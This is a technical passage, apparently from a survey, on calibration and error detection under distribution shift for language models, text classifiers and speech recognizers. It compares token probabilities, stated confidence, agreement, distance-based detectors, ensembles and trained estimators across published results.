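Calibration seems to depend on the kind of further training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on examples of good replies, and a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies where one is marked as better. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was not. Training on example replies uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, so the argument about easy improvements still applies. It doesn't apply to DPO or to reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable if they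 earn a reward.

Reinforcement learning can reward overconfidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, and that "Canberra" has a 70% chance of being right and "Sydney" a 30% chance. A model that answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always answers "Canberra", it earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for "Canberra" towards 1, even though that answer still has only a 70% chance of being right. Many of the instruction-tuned models in the study were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

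Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also disrupts calibration and can make a model either underconfident or overconfident. Base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest majority or none at all. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make different slips, the confidence in that answer is only 60%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school-level problems, but they were overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level ones. The theory doesn't predict the direction of the error, only that calibration is no longer guaranteed, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has written out its reasoning.

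### Token probabilities in reasoning models

An ordinary user receives a single response, so it matters how much the token probabilities of that response reveal about errors. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) measured this for nine open models that reason before answering, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The tests used two collections of mathematics problems and three of factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and data. The table gives averages, with the AUROC for detecting errors calculated within each collection.

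| Score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 10.2% | 29.3% | 65.5% |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 14.7% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| Confidence stated in words | 13.5% | 40.1% | 63.5% |
| Agreement with 100 other responses | 3.7% | 14.4% | 83.6% |

The two scores based on token probabilities are geometric means, one over the whole response and one over only the final answer. Neither separates right from wrong answers well, and the final-answer score does worse, even though the whole response includes many reasoning tokens that have little to do with the answer. One likely reason is that the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. After "so the total is 12", the token "12" in the final answer may have a probability of 0.999 even if the addition was wrong. Speech recognizers have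 the same problem when a decoder's earlier words make its next word easy to predict.

Agreement does much better because each of the other 100 responses reasons from the start, so a slip in one may not appear in the others. It still requires 100 extra responses, and its ECE of 14.4% on factual questions means that models often repeated the same wrong answer. If all 100 responses give the wrong answer "Sydney", agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is zero. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limitation of all methods that rely on repeated sampling.

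Zollo and colleagues reduce the computation needed by generating extra responses only while fitting a correction. They take questions without known answers, generate two responses to each, and record only whether the two agree. One comparison gives little information about its question, but many together are informative. Suppose 100 responses each have an average token probability of about 0.95, and the second response agrees with the first in 60 cases. The correction then gives later responses with an average of 0.95 a confidence of 0.60. The researchers fit the correction with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the original score increases.

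This correction lowered the ECE of whole-response token probabilities from 10.2% to 4.5% on mathematics and from 29.3% to 9.4% on factual questions. But the AUROC fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.7%. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, apart from some new ties, so it doesn't make errors easier to pick out.

Base models are better calibrated, but taking a reasoning model's confidence from its base version may not help. Zollo and colleagues tried scores of this kind and found them poorly calibrated too.

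### Asking the model about its answer

Confidence stated in words is a different measurement from a token probability. When a user asks the model to add a number such as "90%" to its answer, the model generates that number as text, so it need not match the probability of any wording or meaning. A model that writes "90%" after the answer "Sydney" may have given "Sydney" a token probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

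A third option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "True". The idea is that recognizing a wrong answer can be easier than producing a right one. Hedna and colleagues compared this score with stated confidence in four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered four blocks of 500 questions, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions (from TruthfulQA), in that order.

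For one of the models, Llama 3.2-3B, the ECE was 17.0% for stated confidence and 16.1% for the probability of "True". One reason for the small difference may be that models tend to confirm any answer they see. To correct for this, the researchers also asked the model about alternative answers and compared the results. If P(a) is the probability of "True" for answer a, the corrected score is:

exp(P(a)/T) / (exp(P(a)/T) + Σ exp(P(d)/T))

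where the sum covers the alternatives d and T is a temperature. The ECE fell to 6.5%. But this formula also puts a low ceiling on confidence. With three alternatives and the temperature of 0.7 used for this model, the score can't exceed 58% even if the model is certain that its answer is right and the others are wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from lowering every score.

They then adjusted the model's weights as it worked through the questions, to move its stated confidence towards the corrected score. A change in the average entropy of the model's output triggered each round of adjustment. This cut the ECE of stated confidence by 56% to 78% across the four models, and the ECE for Llama 3.2-3B fell to 5.0%. The adjustment does not use correct answers, an important advantage when the subject changes. But they chose its settings by comparing results across configurations,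 so the gain may be smaller on a stream of questions they had not studied.

It isn't clear whether token probabilities or stated confidence is better in general. Hedna and colleagues cite earlier research in which stated confidence was usually better calibrated for models trained with human feedback. But Zollo and colleagues found that stated confidence did worse than whole-response token probabilities on both ECE and AUROC for the reasoning models they tested, even with the best of ten prompts for eliciting it.

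The choice of method can depend on whether users can get a model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can get them, and vLLM, the program that Zollo and colleagues used, returns them on request. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may return only text, but users can still ask the model to state its confidence or compare several responses. Zollo and colleagues also tested a version of their method for such services. A separate open model turns the question and response into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier predicts agreement. The classifier's predictions had an AUROC of 70.5%, better than the token probabilities.

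### Unfamiliar to what?

Distribution shift is harder to establish for a large language model than for a classifier trained on film reviews and tested on kettle reviews. Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text and seldom publish a full list of the contents. Researchers who test a model on TriviaQA, which has been public since 2017, usually can't rule out that its training text included the same questions with their answers. An obscure question in a rare language may be unlike the training data, but proving it would require searching that data.

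Most recent tests therefore measure a shift from a smaller dataset that the researchers control, such as the questions they used in a final stage of training, to fit a correction, or to choose a threshold. A model's earlier training can include plenty of trivia even if its confidence training used only mathematics. Poor results in such a test show that the correction or threshold does not transfer. They do not show that the questions were new to the model.

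Older work on translation and summarization had better-defined training data, where each model learned one task from one collection. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that the perplexity of such a model's own output was a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because its values overlapped heavily for familiar and unfamiliar data. The perplexity of the input is a different test, and it had worked well for detecting reviews from a new source. Output perplexity can be low even for an unfamiliar article, because the summary can consist of ordinary phrases that are easy to predict from one another.

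### New languages and new question sets

Zollo and colleagues repeated their tests with corrections fitted on one kind of question and used on another. In the language tests, they divided mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance languages and the rest, and fitted the correction on one group. In the other tests, they fitted it on one collection of questions and used it on another, either between the two mathematics collections or among the three collections of factual questions. The table gives the average ECE. The fourth row is for a score that a small classifier computes from the model's internal activations, after training that uses only agreement between responses.

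| Score | New languages | Other mathematics set | Other factual set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 13.5% | 10.1% | 29.0% |
| Confidence stated in words | 17.5% | 13.5% | 39.8% |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 8.1% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Score learned from activations | 7.6% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Agreement with 100 responses | 4.5% | 3.5% | 14.1% |

The uncorrected token probabilities have nearly the same ECE here as in the first table, 10.1% against 10.2% for mathematics. This doesn't mean that they withstand shifts, because nobody had fitted them to either collection, and so they had no fit that could become outdated in this test.

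The corrected token probabilities, by contrast, lost their advantage on mathematics. Their ECE was 4.5% when the correction came from the same collection and 14.0% when it came from the other, which is worse than with no correction. The same token probability must have corresponded to different rates of agreement in the two collections. For instance, responses averaging 0.95 might agree 90% of the time on easy problems but only 60% on hard ones, so a correction fitted on either set would be wrong for the other. On factual questions, the ECE nearly doubled, from 9.4% to 18.0%, but was still well below the uncorrected 29.0%.

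Changing the language did less damage, but the problems came from the easiest part of the collection, and the languages, such as Spanish, Russian and Arabic, are common in training text. The study does not report AUROC under these shifts, so their effect on the ranking is unknown.

### From mathematics to trivia

Models can also learn to state more accurate confidence, which may or may not carry over to new subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model attempted each problem several times, stating one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewarded the model when the first confidence was close to the share of its attempts that succeeded, and when the second was close to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

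The reward for the model's stated confidence was 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Exaggerating therefore lowers the average reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average and stating 100% earns 0.70. The model also earned a reward for each correct answer, because otherwise it could have scored well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

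The researchers tested the models on new mathematics problems, GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They compared CALIBER with the same model before this training and with a version rewarded only for correct answers. The table gives the larger model's results, using the confidence stated after answering.

| Test | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE: before / correctness only / CALIBER | AUROC: before / correctness only / CALIBER |
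|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.7% | 13.7% / 16.2% / 2.2% | 60.9% / 52.8% / 79.7% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 24.8% / 40.0% / 2.5% | 62.6% / 50.3% / 73.1% |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 29.8% / 41.8% / 11.1% | 59.7% / 50.9% / 85.7% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88.7% / 94.2% / 39.9% | 58.3% / 50.6% / 67.3% |

The version trained only for correctness stated almost complete certainty on every test. On SimpleQA, it was right 5.1% of the time and had an ECE of 94.2%, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. Its confidence was about as high on mathematics, where it was right 83.3% of the time. Its AUROC was close to 50% on all four tests, so its stated confidence was useless for finding errors, even on the kind of problem it had trained on.

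CALIBER's average confidence, inferred from its accuracy and ECE, was between 79% and 84% on mathematics but at most 45% on SimpleQA. Its accuracy fell much further, to about 5%. On TriviaQA, its probabilities were less accurate than on mathematics but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The smaller model benefited less. On GPQA, its ECE fell from 41.9% to 9.3%, but its AUROC barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.5%. The training lowered its confidence without making that confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong. In mathematics, a larger model trained to state its confidence only before answering had a similar result, with an ECE of 2.3% and an AUROC of 50.8%, about what a model would get by stating its average accuracy every time.

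Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two rewards, so that the confidence stated after answering had to match the share of successful attempts. For the larger model, this raised the ECE on GPQA from 2.5% to 14.3% and on TriviaQA from 11.1% to 25.6%. They suggest that if the model first estimates a question's difficulty, its later estimate can reflect how likely the particular answer is to be right, but they have not tested this directly.

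These results are for confidence stated in words and don't show what happened to the token probabilities of the answers. The comparison model from before this training was also not a base model, since it had already had other training, including some to make it state confidence in the required format.

### From easier problems to harder ones

Someone who only wants to know when to trust an answer needs a threshold rather than a calibrated probability. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds with conformal risk control, which guarantees a maximum average error rate if the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. They counted wrong answers as errors, but not abstentions. A target of 5% means that, on average, at most 5 of every 100 questions, including those the system declines, should receive a wrong answer.

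The confidence score measures agreement among 16 solutions that the model writes for each problem. A separate reward model judges the quality of each solution, and better solutions count for more in a vote on the answer. The score is the winning answer's share of that weighted vote. With 200 labelled problems and a 5% error target, the method picks the lowest threshold at which the system answers no more than 9 of them wrongly. This limit is one fewer than 5% of 200, to allow for chance variation in the sample.

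Agreement works well within one source. On the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset, an ordinary majority vote of Qwen3-8B's solutions was right 53.6% of the time. With a 10% target, an unweighted version of the method answered half the problems and got 84.4% of those right.

The researchers then chose thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and applied them to MATH. The accuracy column gives the share of problems the weighted vote got right when it was not allowed to abstain. The last column gives the result for a 10% target after they chose the threshold again using 25 labelled MATH problems.

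| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K → MATH | Wrong answers, 5% target | Wrong answers, 10% target | Wrong answers, 10% target, 25 MATH labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% → 71.8% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 86.8% → 62.3% | 15.0% | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 90.6% → 58.7% | 34.1% | 40.9% | 6.1% |

For two of the three models, the error rate was 2.6 to 6.8 times the target. Qwen3-1.7B, the only model for which the two collections were about equally hard, stayed below the target.

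Gemma would have been wrong on only 9.4% of GSM8K problems if it had answered them all, so the 10% target gave it almost no reason to abstain. The resulting threshold was so low that the system answered 99.4% of the MATH problems, and about 41% of its votes there were wrong. Even a score that ranked the answers perfectly could have failed in this way.

Gemma's vote was wrong about 4.6 times as often on MATH as on GSM8K, and at the 5% target each wrong answer was also 1.7 times as likely to pass the threshold. For the DeepSeek model, the corresponding factors were 2.9 and 1.1, so nearly all of the increase in wrong answers passing the threshold came from harder problems rather than from higher agreement on wrong answers.

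A threshold chosen on a harder dataset causes the opposite problem, making the model withhold too many answers. When Gu and colleagues chose a threshold on MATH with a 10% error target and used it on GSM8K, Gemma gave wrong answers to 0.1% of the problems but answered only 9% of them. It could have answered every problem and still met the target.

Twenty-five labelled problems from the new source brought the average error rate below the target in every case, but the models left many problems unanswered. With so few labels and a 10% target, the method allows only one wrong answer among the 25, which makes the threshold strict. On MATH, Qwen3-1.7B still answered 62% of the problems, but the DeepSeek model answered 41% and Gemma only 19%. The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of 25 problems, so some sets can still give a threshold that is too low.

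With a 5% target, none of the numbers of labels that Gu and colleagues tried was enough for Gemma on MATH. Even with 200 labels, the system declined every problem, because all 16 solutions agreed on an answer marked wrong more often than the target allowed. Some of these answers may have been right but not recognized by the automatic marking, a problem that the researchers found limited another model's results on MATH. The rest were errors that could not be detected from the agreement between solutions.

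## Do other detectors hold up better under the same shifts?

Several detectors recognize unfamiliar text better than softmax confidence does, but their largest gains come on shifts where the classifier still gets most answers right. This better recognition helps find errors mainly when the unfamiliar text belongs to none of the known classes. In speech, researchers have tested detectors on errors directly. A large estimator built from a pretrained recognizer beat softmax confidence on all nine test sets in one study. Smaller trained detectors often lost their advantage on speech unlike their training data.

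### What the other detectors measure

A text classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer turns the representation into logits. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the logits, so the other detectors are designed to use information it leaves out.

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum that the softmax divides by:

E = ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

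Suppose a model gives one text logits of 4, 1 and 0, and another text logits of −2, −5 and −6. Both have a softmax confidence of 0.94, but their energy scores are 4.07 and −1.93, so a detector that uses energy scores would treat the second text as less familiar. This may be wrong. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so training does not directly reward high energy scores on familiar text.

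The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation h lies from the nearest class of training texts:

D(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average representation of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the numbers in a representation vary within a class and how they vary together. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text that differs from the class average only in the first number, by 2, has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by 2 only in the second number, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

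A nearest-neighbour detector scales every representation to length 1 and measures the distance from the input to the kth closest training text. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, training on artificial examples of unfamiliar text called pseudo-outliers. The researchers make these by masking words in training texts, starting with the words that receive the most attention from the classifier, until the text's Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of the ordinary training texts. A request to book a flight might lose "flight" and then "book", leaving a sentence that still looks like a request but fits no intent. They then train a second network with the pseudo-outliers as an extra class.

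That training uses a contrastive loss from Zhou and colleagues, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The penalty for a pair of texts i and j is:

same class: ‖h_i − h_j‖²

different classes: max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_j‖²)

where ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the current batch. Tighter classes should leave more empty space between them, where unfamiliar texts can stand out.

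| Detector | Access needed | Data needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | logits | none | almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | representations | labelled training texts | one distance per class |
| Nearest neighbours | representations | stored training texts, without labels | a search through them |
| Pseudo-outliers | attention and weights | labelled training texts, partly masked | training and running a second network |

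None of these needs real examples of unfamiliar text, although an engineer still has to choose a threshold.

### Where the gains come from

Kim and colleagues compared the detectors on RoBERTa classifiers. Two of their shifts are between SST-2 film reviews and Yelp business reviews. The other two repeat Arora and colleagues' tests with stories on new subjects and with IMDB reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar texts.

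| Score | SST-2 to Yelp | Yelp to SST-2 | New news subjects | Edited IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.1% | 80.8% | 74.1% | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Energy score | 61.5% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.6% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 90.2% | 97.1% | 80.2% | 60.5% | 82.0% |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training with pseudo-outliers | 92.8% | 97.6% | 81.8% | 61.2% | 83.3% |

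Contrastive training accounts for most of the improvement, and the pseudo-outliers add only 1.3 points to the average. The best method beats softmax confidence by 13 points on average, but the advantage varies between shifts. It is largest, at 26 points, from SST-2 to Yelp, where a warning is least needed, since RoBERTa became slightly more accurate on that shift in Arora and colleagues' test. Perplexity did even better there in their test, at 98.7%. The advantage is only 8 points on the new news subjects, where every answer is wrong.

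Every detector had trouble with the edited IMDB reviews, probably because a favourable review edited into an unfavourable one looks like any other unfavourable review. The classifier labels the review correctly if it detects the change in sentiment. Otherwise, the review's representation stays among those of the favourable reviews, so distance-based detectors don't flag the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also tested detectors whose settings must be chosen using unfamiliar examples. ODIN changes the temperature and slightly alters the input, while ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network. Both averaged only about 71%, even though the researchers chose the best settings on the test data itself.

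Other scores calculated from the same logits tend to fail when softmax confidence does. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, the classifiers accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images with softmax confidence, and over 60% with the energy score, entropy or the largest logit.

These detectors work better on requests to a virtual assistant. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on 150 intents and tested it on requests that fit none of them. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 95.7%, and Mahalanobis distance had 97.6%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary requests, softmax confidence let through 20% of the out-of-scope ones, the energy score 16% and Mahalanobis distance 13%. Any answer to an out-of-scope request is wrong, so using Mahalanobis distance instead of softmax confidence prevented more than a third of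 these errors.

### Near-perfect detection without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make new domains harder to recognize. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured distances in RoBERTa before fine-tuning and compared them with scores from versions fine-tuned for ten epochs. The table shows three of the shifts they tested. RTE consists of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia.

| Score | Newsgroups to RTE | IMDB to SST-2 | New news subjects |
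|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Energy score, fine-tuned | 85.3% | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 92.2% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, no fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.7% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis, no fine-tuning | 100.0% | 99.6% | 55.0% |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa places texts from one source close together, whatever their labels, and texts from another source far away. Fine-tuning splits texts from the fine-tuning source into a separate cluster for each class. A text from another source then often falls between these clusters, where a distance-based detector can miss it.

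The split helps when the unfamiliar texts come from the same source but belong to new classes. Before fine-tuning, stories on the new subjects were mixed in with the familiar ones, and Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing. After fine-tuning, nearest-neighbour distance reached 92.4%, eight points more than softmax confidence. Detecting both kinds of shift would therefore require distances from both the original and the fine-tuned network. The original RoBERTa cannot replace the classifier, because without fine-tuning it labels newsgroup posts no better than chance.

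On the shift from IMDB to SST-2, fine-tuning for ten passes through the training data instead of one lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 95.1% to 89.3% but raised that of softmax confidence from 69.9% to 78.1%. The extra passes barely changed accuracy on IMDB (93.8% to 93.9%), so Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early for distance-based detection.

### Why finding a new domain does not find errors

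Even a perfect detector of new domains can be nearly useless for finding errors. A RoBERTa model trained on IMDB mislabels about 6% of IMDB reviews, and Arora and colleagues found that its accuracy was about six points lower on SST-2. Suppose it labels 1,000 reviews from each collection and makes 60 mistakes on IMDB and 120 on SST-2. A perfect domain detector flags everything from SST-2, which includes 120 of the 180 mistakes but also 880 of the 1,820 correct answers. If its ranking within each collection is unrelated to errors, its AUROC for detecting errors is 59%.

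If we replace the SST-2 reviews with 1,000 requests that fit none of the known classes, the same perfect detector catches 1,000 of the 1,060 mistakes and flags no correct answers, so its AUROC for errors is 97%. It separates the sources equally well in both cases, but its AUROC for errors differs because the old labels still apply to the reviews and not to the requests.

Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting all unfamiliar text is more cautious than selective prediction, which rejects only doubtful answers. They argue that this caution suits high-risk uses, where an expert can check rare cases. That is reasonable if unfamiliar texts are rare, but a classifier moved permanently from film reviews to business reviews would send every review to the expert.

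### Newer distance detectors

Models that write summaries or translations have no fixed classes, so detectors usually average the representations of all the tokens in a text and measure how far the average is from the training data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging can hide what is unusual. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Every text then averages to (0, 0), so the detector can't tell the two kinds apart.

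Their detector uses a weighted average instead. The weight of token s is:

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t)

where z_s is the token's representation and w is a list of numbers learned from familiar texts. With β = 0, all the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary average. With β = 1 and w = (1, 1), the token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight in a familiar text, so the weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). The two tokens of an unfamiliar text still get equal weights, and their average stays at (0, 0). The full method learns many such lists and adds up the squared differences.

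Hofmann and colleagues tested the new method on a model trained to summarize BBC articles. The unfamiliar inputs were articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, articles from a wider range of publishers, Reddit posts and chat conversations. Over these four sources, AUROC averaged 63.8% for the perplexity of the summary, 79.3% for its token entropy, 88.4% for the Mahalanobis distance of the averaged input and 98.9% for the new method. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles alone, perplexity had an AUROC of 41.7%, which is worse than guessing, while the new method reached 97.5%.

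These figures measure whether a score can be used to identify an article's source, but unfamiliar articles can also cause obvious errors. Hofmann and colleagues cite an example from Ren, Luo and colleagues, whose model was trained on BBC articles and often summarized CNN articles with the stock phrase "All images are copyrighted". In translation, unfamiliar sentences remained difficult to detect. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentences, the new method still accepted 70% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier detector.

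Distance detectors can also succeed for trivial reasons, such as a difference in text length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested detectors that measure how a language model's representations change from layer to layer. One separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but this fell to 53.0% when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Another fell only from 89.0% to 82.8%, so length doesn't explain every success. Length could explain part of the near-perfect separation of IMDB from SST-2, because IMDB reviews are much longer.

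On several kinds of text, Saghir's own distance score ranked the unfamiliar texts as more ordinary than the familiar ones. After matching for length, its AUROC was 44.4% with ordinary tweets as the familiar texts and hateful tweets as the unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same measurements, so the measurements did contain useful information.

The reason is that a group's average squared distance from a reference point has two parts:

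average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread around that centre

Suppose two familiar texts lie at −3 and 3 on a line and the reference point is their centre, 0. Their average squared distance from the reference point is 9, all from their spread. Two unfamiliar texts at 1 and 2 have a centre at 1.5, farther from the reference point, but their average squared distance is only 2.5, with 2.25 from the position of their centre and 0.25 from their spread. Both unfamiliar texts are closer to the reference point than either familiar text, so a distance detector would rate them as more familiar.

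The hateful tweets, toxic messages to a chatbot and ironic tweets all showed this pattern. It isn't universal. In ten earlier comparisons that Saghir reviewed, five AUROCs were clearly above 50% and the other five were inconclusive. Reversing the score would make it work for hateful tweets but fail for spam, and choosing the direction for each task requires labelled unfamiliar examples.

### Ensembles

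An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained networks. Disagreement among them can distinguish an unfamiliar input from one that is ambiguous. Suppose one network gives "praise" a probability of 0.9 and "complaint" 0.1, and a second gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each label, with an entropy of 0.693, while each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, measures their disagreement. If both networks had given each label 0.5, the average would be the same but the difference would be zero.

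Malinin and Gales extended this idea in 2021 to models that output a sequence of tokens, such as translators and speech recognizers. The main drawback is having to train and run several networks. Dropout approximates this with only one network, but its gains on shifted data were inconsistent in the tests described earlier.

K-Folden, another ensemble from 2021, is designed for missing classes. Kim and colleagues describe replacing a classifier that has K classes with K networks, each with a different class hidden. Each network learns to label the visible classes and to spread its probability evenly over them when it is given an example of the hidden one. If the classes are sport, politics and science, the network without science should give a science story 50% for sport and 50% for politics. The method then averages all K predictions. The assistant with 150 intents would need 150 networks.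 The method also can't work with two classes, because each network would have only one label to choose from.

### Trained estimators for speech

For speech, researchers have tested how well alternatives detect transcription errors. Aggarwal and colleagues transcribed nine speech collections with Whisper-large and compared four scores for each word. The first, the softmax score, was the lowest token probability in the word. The second came from a small estimator with 96 million parameters, modelled on one that Qiu and colleagues built at Google, which uses information from inside the recognizer.

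For the other two, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large. They replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Each modified model receives the audio and the finished transcript, and its output at the last token of each word is that word's confidence score.

All three trained estimators learned from about 1,700 hours of English recordings with correct transcripts from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Their training data did not include the other eight collections. The table gives the AUROC for separating right words from wrong ones.

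| Recordings | WER | Softmax | Small estimator | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (familiar) | 10.1% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Clear audiobooks | 2.6% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Harder audiobooks | 5.3% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| European Parliament | 7.1% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Speech in homes | 25.5% | 69.4% | 73.2% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
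| Read sentences (FLEURS) | 6.3% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 68.2% | 85.1% |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 79.4% | 73.2% | 77.4% | 86.3% |

The small estimator beat softmax confidence by two points on Common Voice but did worse on five of the eight unfamiliar collections. Averaged over those eight, its AUROC was 74.6%, against 75.2% for softmax confidence. The fine-tuned Whisper-large did best on every collection, and its advantage over softmax confidence grew from 8 points on Common Voice to an average of 12 on the other eight.

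Aggarwal and colleagues nevertheless write that the small estimator consistently outperforms softmax confidence. On the parliamentary speeches, its AUPR with errors as the positive cases was 27.9%, compared with 22.0% for softmax confidence, so the words it rated most doubtful probably included more real errors even though its overall ranking was worse. But on Italian, it did worse than softmax confidence on all four of the study's measures.

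Whisper-large probably succeeded because it was pretrained on 680,000 hours of speech, while the small estimator was not. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because the Whisper-tiny version has only 39 million parameters and still beat the small estimator on seven of the eight unfamiliar collections. But Whisper-tiny did worse than softmax confidence on three of the eight, including Italian, so pretraining did not fully protect a small model from the shift.

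Whisper-large needs no access to the recognizer's internals, so it can also check other systems. On the harder audiobooks, it distinguished correct from incorrect words in the output of a company's recognizer with an AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 86.2% for the company's own confidence scores. The drawback is having to run a second large model on every recording.

### When the detector meets its own shift

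A trained detector has its own training data, so it can face a distribution shift even when the recognizer does not. Whisper was trained on French before these tests, but the small estimator was trained only on English. The estimators that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained on audiobooks also lost much of their advantage on telephone calls.

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) shows a more extreme failure. The study tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept speech. Each has about a thousand attention heads, which assign weights to parts of the audio and of the text. One of the study's four measurements is the share of a head's attention that goes to the audio rather than to the words already written:

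audio ratio = attention to audio / (attention to audio + attention to written text)

The others measure how similar the attention to the audio is from one token to the next, and how widely each head spreads its attention over the audio and over the text. The researchers expected these patterns to change when a model stops relying on the recording. They trained logistic regression classifiers on these measurements from 40,000 recordings of parliamentary speeches in four languages, and tested them on other speeches and on English telephone calls.

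On the speeches, the attention detectors beat token entropy and perplexity. On the calls, Qwen-2-Audio hallucinated in 20.6% of utterances, but the detector that used all the measurements flagged 76% of all utterances. In 1,000 utterances, it would catch about 198 of the 206 hallucinations and raise about 560 false alarms. Perplexity flagged 38% of utterances and caught 83% of the hallucinations.

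Some of those false alarms may have been real hallucinations, because the labels came from an automatic rule based on the WER and the difference in meaning. On a human-checked sample, the rule was nearly always right when it labeled something a hallucination, but it found only 44% of the hallucinations. If it missed the same share on the calls, about 46% of the utterances would have contained hallucinations, which is still far below 76%.

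The study blames the threshold, noting that the detector's AUPR was about as high on calls as on speeches. But hallucinations were much more common in the calls, and a guessing detector's AUPR equals their share, which was about 3% on the speeches and 21% (Qwen) or 16% (Voxtral) on the calls. A simple correction rescales the AUPR so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100%:

corrected AUPR = (AUPR − share of hallucinations) / (1 − share of hallucinations)

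| Model | Score | AUPR: speeches / calls | Corrected: speeches / calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio | Perplexity | 49% / 69% | 47% / 61% |
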